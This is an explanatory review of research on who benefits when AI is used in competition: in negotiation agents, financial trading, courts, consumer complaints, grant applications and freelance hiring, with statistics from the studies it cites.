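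Unnoticed losses could make a lead last longer, because people who don't know they are losing have no reason to upgrade. Someone whose agent sells a bike for $38 normally never learns that another agent would have got $65, whereas a losing candidate learns the result on election night. Personal experience is also a poor guide, because the average participant took part in only about five deals in the real market, while Anthropic used 782 deals from all four markets to estimate the price effects.

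Suppose that 1,000 shoppers each lose $50 a year to shops with better agents, and that people who notice a loss halve it within 18 months. If everyone notices, the total falls from $50,000 to $25,000 a year. If only 200 notice, it falls to $45,000, and it can never drop below $40,000 because the other 800 keep losing $50 each.

A large retailer can notice a weak agent more easily than an individual can, because it can assign two agents to its sales at random and see within days which one gets better prices. Businesses that trade constantly would therefore have an advantage over people who buy a car once a decade and may not notice their losses. This advantage has limits, because people may get a better agent without knowing they need one, for example when a supplier replaces an old model for all its customers.

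*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two proposed remedies: a basic agent service for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. It also points out that agents could reduce the power online platforms have over their users, so people with modest agents might still be better off than they are today.

### Do other studies of unequal agents agree?

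In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over cars, electronics and property. Only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and each buyer's agent had a budget. When both sides used DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, buyers got an average discount of 6% off the retail price. Sellers with weaker agents received 9.5% less than in those evenly matched deals, and buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more.

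These percentages come from only 39 bargaining cases that every pair of models completed. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so expensive property probably dominates the percentages. The weak models, such as GPT-3.5, were already old in 2025, and they made mistakes that cost money whoever was on the other side. One small model went over its buyer's budget in 12% of cases, compared with 2% for DeepSeek-R1.

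Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, used newer models and found a more complicated pattern. They ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. In this setting, better agents can increase the total value of the deal as well as win a larger share of it. The most capable models achieved 98.9% of the possible joint gain, and the weakest achieved 91.0%. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations, while the most capable never did.

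If a contract could be worth $100,000 in total, replacing two weak agents with two strong ones would add about $7,900 for the parties to share. Both sides could end up better off, whereas equal improvement changes nothing in a pure contest.

The split of the gain depended on which company had made each model. Among OpenAI's models, the better one got more. A buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2% when it switched from GPT-5.2 to the weaker GPT-5-mini. But against other companies' models, Alibaba's best model kept only 27% of the gain as a seller, despite being highly capable. Google's best model kept 48% as a seller and took 67% as a buyer.

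All three studies find that a stronger model gets better terms than a weaker one from the same company. In Anthropic's market, buyers and sellers gained about equally from the better model, but Zhu and colleagues found that the seller's model mattered far more than the buyer's. Liang and Xu also found that a model that is strong overall can still be a weak seller, which makes it harder to match agents by ability.

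The instructions that Liang and Xu gave their agents also mattered more than Anthropic's results suggest. Each agent's instructions stated how much each side lost from delay, and this setting accounted for 90% of the explained variation in shares. A company can tell its agent to act more patiently than the company really is, at no cost. The best setting depends on the model and on whether it is buying or selling, so finding it takes some testing.

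In some bargaining games, people without AI did better than those who used it. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) studied groups who could use AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that negotiated for them. Proposals made with AI produced larger joint gains than proposals people wrote alone. But in the games with delegates, people who didn't use the AI gained more on average than active users, perhaps because they benefited from the good offers that other players' AI made. People chose whether to use the AI, so the non-users may also have been better negotiators to begin with.

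### How fast a trading edge fades

Most bargaining studies cover a few days or a set of simulations, so they can't show how long a gain lasts. Financial market records span years. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, asked language models whether news headlines were good or bad for the companies they mentioned. Their updated analysis covers 4,123 American companies from October 2021 to May 2024. The models were trained only on data from before this period, so they couldn't have memorised what happened to the shares.

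Share prices usually react to news at once, but they often keep drifting in the same direction for another day or two. An investor can profit from the drift by buying shares with good news and betting against shares with bad news. When GPT-4 rated the news as good or bad, this strategy earned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs. The strategy did better with more capable models. Its Sharpe ratio, which measures average return relative to how much returns vary, was 2.97 with GPT-4 and 1.66 with GPT-3.5 over the whole period. It lost money with most of the simplest models.

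The strategy became much less profitable over time.

| Period | Sharpe ratio of the ChatGPT strategy |
|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that prices adjusted faster as more investors used language models, but they call this evidence only suggestive. The largest drop in the strategy's Sharpe ratio happened almost entirely before the public could use either ChatGPT (released in November 2022) or GPT-4 (March 2023). The later drop fits the explanation better, but a Sharpe ratio measured over five months has a margin of error of about 3 in either direction. Returns on other published trading strategies have also declined after publication, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026). Some of those strategies had worked only by chance in the original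 data, and investors learned to exploit others.

Few people could have collected these profits in any case. An investor who replaces every position daily has to buy and sell both the shares with good news and those with bad news. If each of these four trades costs 0.1%, the total is 0.4% a day, more than the strategy earned. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that the strategy was feasible only for traders with very low costs, such as market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell. So although anybody could find these trades with a chatbot, mainly firms that already had an advantage could profit from them.

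### Hedge funds with and without AI

Hedge funds provide a longer record. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, found that funds using AI to choose investments outperformed other funds at first, but that their lead later faded. Before 2017, they led by about half a percentage point a month, or 6% a year, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research. After that, the lead was too small to distinguish from zero. The monthly lead shrank by about 0.06 points a year, fast enough to eliminate it in about eight years.

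Funds that adopted AI early lost their lead too. This is unusually direct evidence against a lasting advantage, because the study follows the early adopters themselves after others had years to catch up. But most of the evidence concerns older kinds of machine learning, and the study identifies AI funds by how they describe their own strategies.

Direct copying may not be the main reason for the decline. If AI funds had all made the same trades, their returns should have risen and fallen together, but the average correlation between the returns of two AI funds was 0.02, compared with 0.12 for two funds without AI. Competitors might have found the same opportunities by other means, or the market as a whole might have become harder to beat.

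Generative AI seems to have given some hedge funds a new advantage. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) estimated how much funds relied on it by checking how closely their trades followed ChatGPT's reading of companies' calls with investors. By this measure, 21% of hedge fund companies used generative AI in 2022, over 40% in 2023 and nearly 60% in 2024. A hedge fund company at the 75th percentile of reliance earned 2% to 4% a year more than one at the 25th, after adjusting for risk.

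The measure is indirect, since a good analyst could reach the same conclusions as ChatGPT without using it. But a survey of fund managers supports the measure, because funds that said they used generative AI scored higher on it.

Large, older and more active hedge fund companies earned significantly higher returns from using AI, while small, young and passive ones did not, and neither did other kinds of investment companies. Companies that had hired AI specialists before ChatGPT came out gained much more than the rest. ChatGPT was available to all of them, so the difference probably came from what they combined it with, such as skilled staff and data. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* similarly reports that portfolios AI models recommended to households earned no significant extra return, although the test period was short.

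Sheng and colleagues' results are consistent with the fading lead that Chen, Sialm and Xu found. A fund can use ChatGPT to read company news without describing itself as AI-driven, so the two studies cover different funds. The gains from generative AI are also only a few years old, and the earlier AI funds looked just as successful at first.

### When the race gets faster but the prize stays the same

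High-speed trading shows that competition can shrink a trader's lead without shrinking the total profit available. Traders in Chicago buy and sell a contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, while those in New York trade shares in a fund that tracks the same index. When one price moves, the other is briefly out of date, and the first computer to react can buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one.

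*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) found that the median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but they remained just as profitable, as the Richmond Fed, part of the US central bank, explains. A computer that took 50 milliseconds to react would have been fast enough for most of them in 2005 but far too slow in 2011.

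Competition didn't remove the profit because the size of each price gap depends on the news. Greater speed changes only who collects the money and how soon. Even if every firm had identical technology, the exchange would process one firm's order first, and that firm would take the profit.

A trader who uses a language model to read headlines can profit while the price is still adjusting to the news. As more traders act on the same reading, they push the price closer to its new level before slower traders respond, so less of the move is left to profit from.

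*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) shows that few firms win these races. Ordinary market data record only successful orders, but the paper uses nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015, which also include the orders that arrived too late. Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day. The winner was most often ahead by 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

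| Firms | Share of race wins | Share of race losses |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 55% | 66% |
| Top 6 | 82% | 87% |
| All others | 18% | 13% |

The top six firms account for a larger share of the losses than of the wins, so they seem to dominate by entering so many races rather than by winning an unusually high proportion of them. The average race is worth only about £2, and the races in each of the largest companies' shares add up to around £1,100 a day. Firms need costly equipment to take part, such as microwave links between cities and computers close to the exchange, and it pays off only for a firm that can enter thousands of races a day. Races across the world's stock markets are worth about $5 billion a year in total.

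The speed advantage depends on the rules of the exchange. Budish and colleagues propose collecting orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and carrying them out together at a single price. A firm that is 10 millionths of a second faster than its rivals would then gain only if news arrived in the last 10 millionths of a second of an interval, or about one time in 10,000. Traders would have to compete on price instead of speed. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending races to trade first would cut investors' trading costs by 17%.

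### The edge and the firm that holds it

The London data cover only nine weeks, so they can't show whether the same six firms were still winning years later. But a firm can stay ahead even if each of its methods eventually stops working. Suppose a trading firm finds one new method every year, and each method earns $8 million in its first year and then half as much each year as the year before. After several years, the firm's methods together earn about $16 million a year (8 + 4 + 2 + 1 and so on). A researcher who tracked only one method would see its profits disappear and could miss that the firm's total profits were holding steady.

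Some established trading firms seem to have replaced a lead in speed with a lead in computing power. They once bought specialised chips to react faster. McMurray, in *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*, reports that they now compete on how much computing power they have for machine learning. Jane Street has opened a data centre in Texas, and Hudson River Trading is building an AI laboratory. Established firms can pay for such projects with past trading profits, while a new competitor would have to raise outside money.

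Many of these firms are still doing very well. Davies (2026) reports in *Traders who got $2m in 2025 are doing even better in 2026* that Hudson River Trading's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 74% higher than a year earlier, and that by late November Citadel Securities had already matched its record revenue for all of 2025. Davies credits the right kind of price swings rather than better AI. Funds that use mathematical models to pick investments had a poor year in the same markets, even though many also have plenty of computing power.

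New competitors can now rent much of the AI that once required a specialist team. Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds* argues that success still depends on data, infrastructure and capital. If so, an established firm may lose its lead in AI models and still keep most of what made it profitable.

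## Who gains in court when litigants use AI?

Experience and money can give some parties a lasting advantage in court, as they can in trading. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the law professor Marc Galanter distinguished repeat players, such as insurers, who bring or defend many similar cases, from "one-shotters", such as injured drivers, who rarely go to court.

The insurer writes the contract, employs specialists, gets to know court staff and spreads its costs over thousands of claims. It can risk losing one case for a better average result, while the driver may have too much at stake to take that risk. The insurer can also influence which cases reach a judge. It can settle, paying to end the dispute without a ruling, when it expects a ruling that would hurt it in later cases, and fight on and appeal when it expects a helpful one. Galanter therefore expected precedents, the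 rulings that guide later decisions, to tend to favour repeat players.

Courts are a likely place for a temporary lead in AI to become a lasting advantage. Suppose an insurer faces 1,000 similar claims a year, each worth $10,000, and wins a precedent that lowers claimants' chance of success from 50% to 45%. The precedent saves it $500,000 a year, so it could sensibly spend $200,000 on the appeal, even though its opponent has only $10,000 at stake. If better AI helped the insurer win that appeal, the savings would continue even after every claimant's lawyer had the same system.

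Early adopters of AI have limited scope to make their advantage last by winning precedents. Galanter notes that few cases involve any disagreement about what the rules are or should be. A precedent that one insurer wins also helps every other insurer, including those that never used AI, so it gives insurers a lasting advantage over claimants but not over one another.

Researchers disagree about how much repeat play matters. *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"* holds that a large body of research confirms repeat players' relative success, but Lempert argues in *A Classic at 25* that nobody has yet shown that repeat play matters in litigation. Galanter's figures on the US Supreme Court are mixed. The federal government appealed only a tenth of the defeats it could have appealed, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70% of its appeals, but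 about two thirds of all appeals succeeded, so its careful selection may have added little. When its opponents appealed, it did much better than other parties did in the same position, which suggests that expertise and reputation mattered more.

### More people are suing without a lawyer

AI can give people who rarely go to court some of the help they previously had to buy from a lawyer. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million civil cases filed in US federal courts in fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. "Pro se" litigants represent themselves.

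| Measure | Before ChatGPT's release | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in which the plaintiff had no lawyer | 11.3% | 16.9% |
| The same share in civil rights cases | 28.2% | 35.6% |
| Cases per quarter from plaintiffs without a lawyer | 4,152 | 6,423 |
| Cases per quarter from plaintiffs with a lawyer | 31,654 | 30,637 |

The share without a lawyer was almost flat before ChatGPT, then rose by about three percentage points a year, reaching 22.3% in the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year. The share barely changed in intellectual property cases, which require specialised knowledge, and it fell in immigration cases.

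Cohen-Sasson looked for AI drafting in 12,842 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, filed by self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights and certain other statutory cases. The study scored each complaint on three features of AI-written text: sentences of similar length, words that AI models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. It then flagged those that ranked high on all three combined. Some complaints from before ChatGPT's release were also flagged, so the study subtracted their share from the share flagged afterward. The difference was 13.9 percentage points among complaints that people wrote freely and 4.3 points among those on standard court forms.

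The flag is good evidence that AI drafting became more common, but it can't establish who wrote a particular complaint. The three features increasingly appeared in the same documents, which would be unlikely if they had changed independently. The share of flagged complaints also closely followed the number of ChatGPT users, though this is weaker evidence because any steadily rising trend would have done so.

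Visible AI drafting accounts for only part of the increase in lawsuits. If filings had stayed at their earlier level, there would have been about 35% fewer lawsuits in the later period. The share of complaints flagged as AI-drafted, counting both forms and free text, rose by a net 9.8 percentage points. The two figures cover different sets of cases, but even if every AI-drafted complaint were an extra lawsuit, these complaints would explain less than a third of the increase. The rest may come from people who asked a chatbot whether they had a case and then wrote the complaint themselves, or from causes unrelated to AI.

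Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found a similar increase using a different detector. The detector flagged one of 800 federal complaints from 2019 to 2022, but 18% of a sample from early 2026. The 2026 sample included complaints by lawyers. The number of cases with a self-represented party rose from an average of about 23,000 a year before ChatGPT to 41,490 in 2025, and eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports another 29,323 by May 2026.

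Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that this research can't prove that AI caused the increase. Shah and Levy acknowledge that they have no comparison group, because everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time. Their best evidence is that the increase appeared in all but six states and was concentrated in disputes where drafting the complaint is much of the work, such as civil rights and foreclosure cases. A change in one court's policy could not explain this pattern, but a nationwide change in people's willingness to sue might.

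Most plaintiffs who filed flagged complaints seem to be new to this kind of lawsuit. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79% of flagged complaints came from plaintiffs who had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70% of the others. They were not especially poor. The share of self-represented plaintiffs who asked the court to waive its fee fell from 42% to 36%, although the number who asked rose from roughly 1,760 to 2,310 a quarter. AI can make a complaint cheaper to write, but the federal filing fee is still $405.

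### Filing more without winning more often

Flagged complaints looked more professional but did worse in court. Flagged free-form complaints typically had six legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in unflagged ones.

| Result in finished cases | Flagged as AI-drafted | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
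| Plaintiff won, where the court gave judgment for one side | 3 of 47 | 28 of 333 |

Three wins are too few to show whether AI changed the chance of winning. The difference in dismissals is clearer but may be exaggerated. AI drafting became more common over time, so flagged cases are newer on average. The new cases that have already finished are mostly those that ended quickly, so early dismissals are probably over-represented among them.

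Cohen-Sasson suggests several reasons for the worse results. Federal judges look for facts that make a claim plausible, while AI is better at producing fluent text with many citations. Easier drafting may also bring in weaker cases, and a chatbot that agrees too readily may persuade people that a weak case is strong. The data can't separate these explanations. If AI mainly brings in weaker cases, a given plaintiff might do as well with AI as without it, or better.

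Shah and Levy looked only at the first 180 days of each case to reduce the problem of unfinished cases. Among self-represented cases that ended in that time, judges dismissed about 60% before ChatGPT and 63% afterwards, and the share that settled rose from about 20% to 23%. Self-represented parties won less than 1%. The small change in dismissals is compatible with Cohen-Sasson's larger gap, because if about one complaint in seven is AI-drafted and judges dismiss those 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall rate rises by only about one point.

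More people probably got something from going to court, although each plaintiff's chance of success hardly changed. The number of quick settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Plaintiffs usually get something from a settlement, though nobody has measured how much these plaintiffs received. AI can therefore benefit people who would never have sued without it, even if it doesn't improve their chance of success.

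The work in each case has also grown. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases generated 38% more docket entries (motions, responses, orders and other recorded steps) in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT, and cases with lawyers on both sides generated 23% more. Shah and Levy warn of an arms race in which both parties file more and take up more of the judge's time without settling more disputes. This resembles the two campaigns that each pay for AI and end up with the same odds as before.

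### Do weaker lawyers gain more?

The first controlled trial of AI in legal work, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), randomly assigned law students to complete realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. Students using GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality improved, the least skilled students benefited most.

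Newer tools also improved quality. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview and Vincent AI, a legal tool that looks up sources before it answers. Each of 127 students did two tasks with each tool and two without AI. The tools raised productivity by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025) reports that the work was considerably better in four of the six. The improvements were mainly in litigation tasks, such as analysing a complaint, and not in drafting a contract.

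A third trial, with about 100 students, tested whether the benefit lasts once the AI is gone. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* (2026) reports that students who used AI to summarise a set of legal materials did 50% to 70% better than those who did not. They also did better on the next task, which everyone completed without AI. That task seems to have built on the same materials, so they may have done better because they already understood the materials better, rather than because they had become better lawyers.

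Finally, all the students used AI to revise their memos. Weak drafts often improved, while strong ones sometimes got worse. AI may have narrowed the gap, but no students revised without it for comparison, and unusually good and bad drafts tend to move towards the average on a second attempt anyway.

These trials probably understate what current systems can do. In a study published in June (Stanford University, 2026), law professors rated answers to contract law questions without knowing who had written them. The AI systems' answers did about as well as those of the best human instructor.

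Practising lawyers also need to learn where to use AI. In *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) gave paid AI tools for up to two months to 91 people working in legal aid, which serves clients who can't afford a lawyer. At the end, 90% said they were more productive. The study didn't measure their speed or the quality of their work, and it had no comparison group without the tools, so it is weak evidence that AI helped.

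The stronger evidence comes from the support that Chien and Kim gave to a random part of the group, which included office hours and examples of how colleagues used AI. Of those with support, 88% reported positive effects, compared with 62% of the others, according to Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap*. As in the experiment with startups, people got more from the same tools when someone showed them what to do. Women were much less likely than men to use AI before the trial, but by the end there was no clear difference.

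Legal aid organisations do not clearly lag behind other lawyers in adopting AI. In a survey by Everlaw, which sells legal software, 74% of them said they used AI, about twice the rate it had found among lawyers generally (*88% of Legal Aid Professionals See AI as Key*). The survey had only 112 respondents, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to answer.

None of these studies put two lawyers on opposite sides of a case, so they can't show whether AI changes who wins.

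### Why parties with many cases may gain more

Even if AI helps weaker lawyers most, a party with thousands of cases can use each improvement thousands of times. Suppose a debt collector spends $100 on preparing a claim and recovers the debt half the time. Suing is worthwhile only for debts above $200. If AI cuts the cost to $50, the threshold falls to $100. With the same costs and odds, a consumer's $150 complaint against a shop also becomes worth pursuing, but the consumer has only one complaint, while the collector may have thousands of small debts that were not worth pursuing before.

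Debt collection lawsuits were increasing long before generative AI. *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field* (Engstrom, 2023) cites research showing that their number in the United States rose from under 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, when they made up a quarter of all civil cases. The studies of self-represented plaintiffs can't show whether AI has added to this growth, because they cover federal courts, while state and local courts handle more than 90% of civil cases. They also find an increase only among people who sue. The number of federal cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896 in 2025.

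Engstrom and Gelbach (2020), in *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism*, expect software that searches millions of documents to make lawsuits cheaper and so narrow the gap in costs between rich and poor litigants. But they expect tools that predict how a case will end to widen the gap in information, because these tools need records of earlier cases, including confidential settlements, which large repeat players have and their opponents don't. The law may protect this lead, since American courts generally let lawyers keep their preparatory work from the other side. Engstrom and Gelbach ask whether that protection should extend to what an AI system produces.

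An older program called Colossus shows how such a lead can last. Insurers have used it since the 1990s to estimate what an injury claim is worth. Before Colossus, adjusters typically multiplied the victim's medical bills and other direct losses by two or three, then used their judgement. Colossus compares the details of the injury with a large database and recommends a settlement range. Some insurers don't let staff offer more without a supervisor's approval.

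Engstrom reports that insurers settle car accident claims for roughly 20% less with the program Colossus than they did before. Most large American insurers came to use it, so it can't have given them much of a lead over one another. Their lead over accident victims could last for decades, because victims could not see the settlement records. But the 20% figure comes from reports rather than a controlled comparison, and critics say some insurers deliberately set the program to make low offers.

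Newer tools also help companies choose which cases to fight. Walmart developed one with a law firm and the technology company LegalMation for recurring disputes, such as those over falls in its shops. The tool drafts documents and predicts the outcome and cost of each case. LegalMation says that one law firm used its tools in 5,000 employment disputes and prepared documents for a sixth to an eighth of the usual cost. With good predictions, a company can settle strong claims and fight weak ones to judgment, which Engstrom calls the "litigation of losers".

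Suppose a company faces 100 claims, half with a 70% chance of success and half with a 30% chance. If it fights a random selection, plaintiffs win about 50% of the cases that reach judgment. If it can identify the strong claims and settle them all, plaintiffs win only about 30% of the rest. Later claimants may then accept smaller settlements because similar cases seem to fail, and appeal judges will mostly see the weak claims.

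No study has yet measured a lasting effect of AI on who wins in court. Win rates alone could not establish one, since in this example they fall by 20 points even though the claims are no weaker and half the plaintiffs have received a settlement. Plaintiffs' win rate in federal cases that reached judgment had also fallen before generative AI, from 70% in 1985 to no more than about 40% in recent decades. Researchers would need to compare settlements as well as judgments in similar cases, before and after both sides had learned to use the same tools, but most settlement records are confidential.

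### How courts could change the balance

Judges have fined lawyers for citing cases that an AI system made up. These penalties may favour litigants who can pay for reliable tools and careful checking. In the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, Vincent AI, which draws on a legal database, produced about as many invented sources as people working without AI, while the general-purpose o1-preview produced more. A self-represented plaintiff with a free chatbot may lack both a legal database and the training to notice a false citation.

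Some courts require lawyers to disclose their use of AI. That may prompt a judge to check the citations, but it doesn't affect who has the better system. Cohen-Sasson argues against banning self-represented people from using AI, because a ban would be hard to enforce and could stop some of them from getting a remedy they deserve. Limiting how many cases each person may file, as some research funders do with grant applications, wouldn't restrict most of the new plaintiffs, who seem to be suing for the first time. It would affect debt collectors far more, if it applied to them.

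Courts could also try to handle more cases. Only Congress can add federal judges, so Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges, who assist district judges, or letting judges use AI more. If courts can't keep up, delays would favour parties that can easily wait, such as insurers with thousands of other claims. There was no sign of such delays by the end of 2025, when self-represented cases were still finishing about as quickly as they had before the pandemic.

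## Who gains when AI is used to compete for grants, benefits and official decisions?

People who want something from a public body usually have to ask in writing, and AI has made these requests much easier to write. Researchers who apply for grants compete with one another for a fixed budget, while a customer who asks a regulator for help against a bank mainly has to persuade the bank. Agencies also compete with each other for money and influence.

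### Complaints about financial companies

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, passes consumers' complaints to the company concerned, which may offer a refund, correct a record or only explain itself. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) analyses 1,134,512 complaints from 2015 to 2024 and estimates that using AI raised the chance of getting relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9).

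In an earlier version of the paper, *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2023) used detection software to score how likely it was that AI had written each complaint. After ChatGPT's release, 49.3% of complaints that scored at least 99% brought relief, compared with 39.9% of those that scored 5% or less.

People who use AI may differ from those who don't, so the researchers also looked at how many homes in each complainant's neighbourhood lacked internet access and how many residents spoke limited English. Both affect whether people use AI but should not otherwise affect a company's decision. Data from before ChatGPT supported this assumption for English but less clearly for internet access, which was already weakly linked to relief.

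The study counts any kind of relief as a success, and the regulator later found that companies had defined "non-monetary relief" differently. These differences probably don't explain the result, because it held in the study's earlier version after the researchers adjusted for which company received the complaint.

Experiments suggest that the writing itself made a difference. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite 20 real complaints without changing the facts, then asked 301 people how likely they would be to offer compensation, on a scale from 1 to 7. Rewriting raised the average rating by 0.31 points. In a separate pilot study, complaints that had won money scored 0.55 points higher than those that had won nothing, so the gain from rewriting was roughly half the gap between successful and unsuccessful complaints. The rewritten complaints also did better in a second experiment, with 400 people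 who had worked in finance.

AI seems to have helped people who would otherwise have struggled. Shin and colleagues found that consumers who were likely to do badly were more likely to use AI. People in areas where many spoke limited English adopted it first, but other areas had caught up by 2024.

Adoption rose quickly and then levelled off. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates that AI had written or substantially changed 15.3% of complaints by August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, and 17.7% a year later. *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society* reports that the share in 2024 ranged from 2.6% in West Virginia to 29.2% in Arkansas. Most complainants could therefore still have gained from AI more than a year and a half after it became available.

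### Grants at two agencies

The evidence on grants is more mixed. For *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) obtained confidential proposals, including failed ones, from two large American universities. About 4,100 had gone to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and 1,600 to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other sciences. They estimated from word choice how much of each abstract AI had written or altered. They then compared proposals by the same researcher, so that differences in researchers' talent would not distort the result.

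At NIH, a proposal at the 75th percentile of AI use was about four percentage points more likely to be funded than one at the 25th. There was no detectable difference at NSF.

Qian and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. A researcher may use AI more for a safe, routine project that would have won funding anyway. At both agencies, proposals with more AI text resembled recently funded work more closely. Style alone probably does not explain the resemblance, because rewriting old abstracts with AI hardly changed their similarity to funded work. NIH reviewers may favour projects that build on what the agency already funds, but the study did not test this.

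Even if AI caused the whole four-point difference, its users would have gained less than four points. Suppose an agency can fund 20 of 100 proposals, so each applicant starts with a 20% chance. If half the applicants then use AI, and their chance rises to 22% while the others' falls to 18%, the users have gained two points and the others have lost two. Once all the applicants use AI, their chances return to 20%.

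Early users would still keep the grants and track record they had gained in the meantime. Among funded NIH projects, those with more AI text in their abstracts also produced about 5% more papers in their first year or two, though they did not clearly produce more highly cited papers.

### When good writing stops being a signal

People who assess applications can also learn to ignore good writing. Before AI, a careful application took effort, so it suggested that the applicant was able and serious. Economists call this a signal, and it works only if weaker applicants find it too hard to copy.

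In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what happened to this signal on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. Their data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between 2021 and mid-2024. They used an AI model to score how well each application fitted the job description.

Before ChatGPT, an application one standard deviation better tailored than another improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when the average bid was $149. Tailored applications also predicted who would finish the job. Afterwards, employers put much less value on tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether a worker would finish. Among applications written with the website's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to have taken less effort.

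| Measure | Before ChatGPT's release | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average length of an application | 89 words | 111 words |
| Applications from workers never hired on the site | 12.5% | 20.7% |
| Chance that an application wins the job (before = 100) | 100 | 45 |
| Share of jobs that employers filled (before = 100) | 100 | 97 |

Galdin and Silbert modelled the market before ChatGPT, then removed written applications from the model to see who loses when applications stop signalling ability. In this simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Able workers tended to charge more, and without written applications they had trouble showing that they were worth the higher price. Their public profiles helped little, because visible characteristics such as reputation explained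 only about 3% of the variation in ability. Employers were about as well off as before, because they got weaker workers but paid less.

Actual hiring may have changed less than the simulation suggests. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found no evidence that AI-written cover letters had affected overall wages or the share of jobs filled. Within six months of workers getting an AI writing tool, however, employers gave less weight to cover letters and more to past work on the platform. This protects able workers with a track record, but talented newcomers can no longer make up for lacking one by writing a careful letter.

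Grant panels and complaint departments could respond in the same way, but good writing does more than signal effort. A clear complaint helps a clerk see which charge is wrong, and it is just as useful when every other complaint is clear too. Shin and colleagues tested complaints that ChatGPT had edited for clarity, coherence or professionalism, and all three kinds did better than the originals by similar amounts. Each kind of editing also improved the other two qualities, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from being understood and how much from making a good impression, which is the only part that should fade as AI use spreads.

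### Limits on how much people can submit

AI also lets people make more submissions, which can overwhelm the institutions that review them. NIH (2025) reported that AI tools had let researchers submit more than 40 applications in a single round. From September 2025 it limited each lead researcher to six applications a year. It also stopped treating applications that AI had "substantially developed" as the applicant's own ideas.

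The NIH notice allows limited help from AI but doesn't specify what share of the text is too much. In the study by Qian and colleagues, abstracts with noticeable AI use clustered at around 10% to 15% AI text. If NIH tolerates that much, the rule will stop mass-produced applications, but applicants will keep most of any advantage they get from writing with AI.

The cap is easier to enforce, and it removes most of the benefit of submitting many applications. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 applications for 100 grants, all with equal chances, and 40 of them come from one researcher. That researcher can expect to win four grants. A cap of six applications per researcher reduces the expected number to about 0.6. For a rival who submits two applications, the expected number rises only from 0.20 to 0.21.

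arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, faced a similar flood. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that monthly submissions doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026 and generated almost 9,000 support tickets that month. On 1 October arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

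Submissions still rose, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has one more day than September, so the daily rate grew by only about 1%, compared with an average of about 3% a month over the previous two years. One month is too short to show whether the cap slowed growth. The total can still rise under a per-person limit if more people submit.

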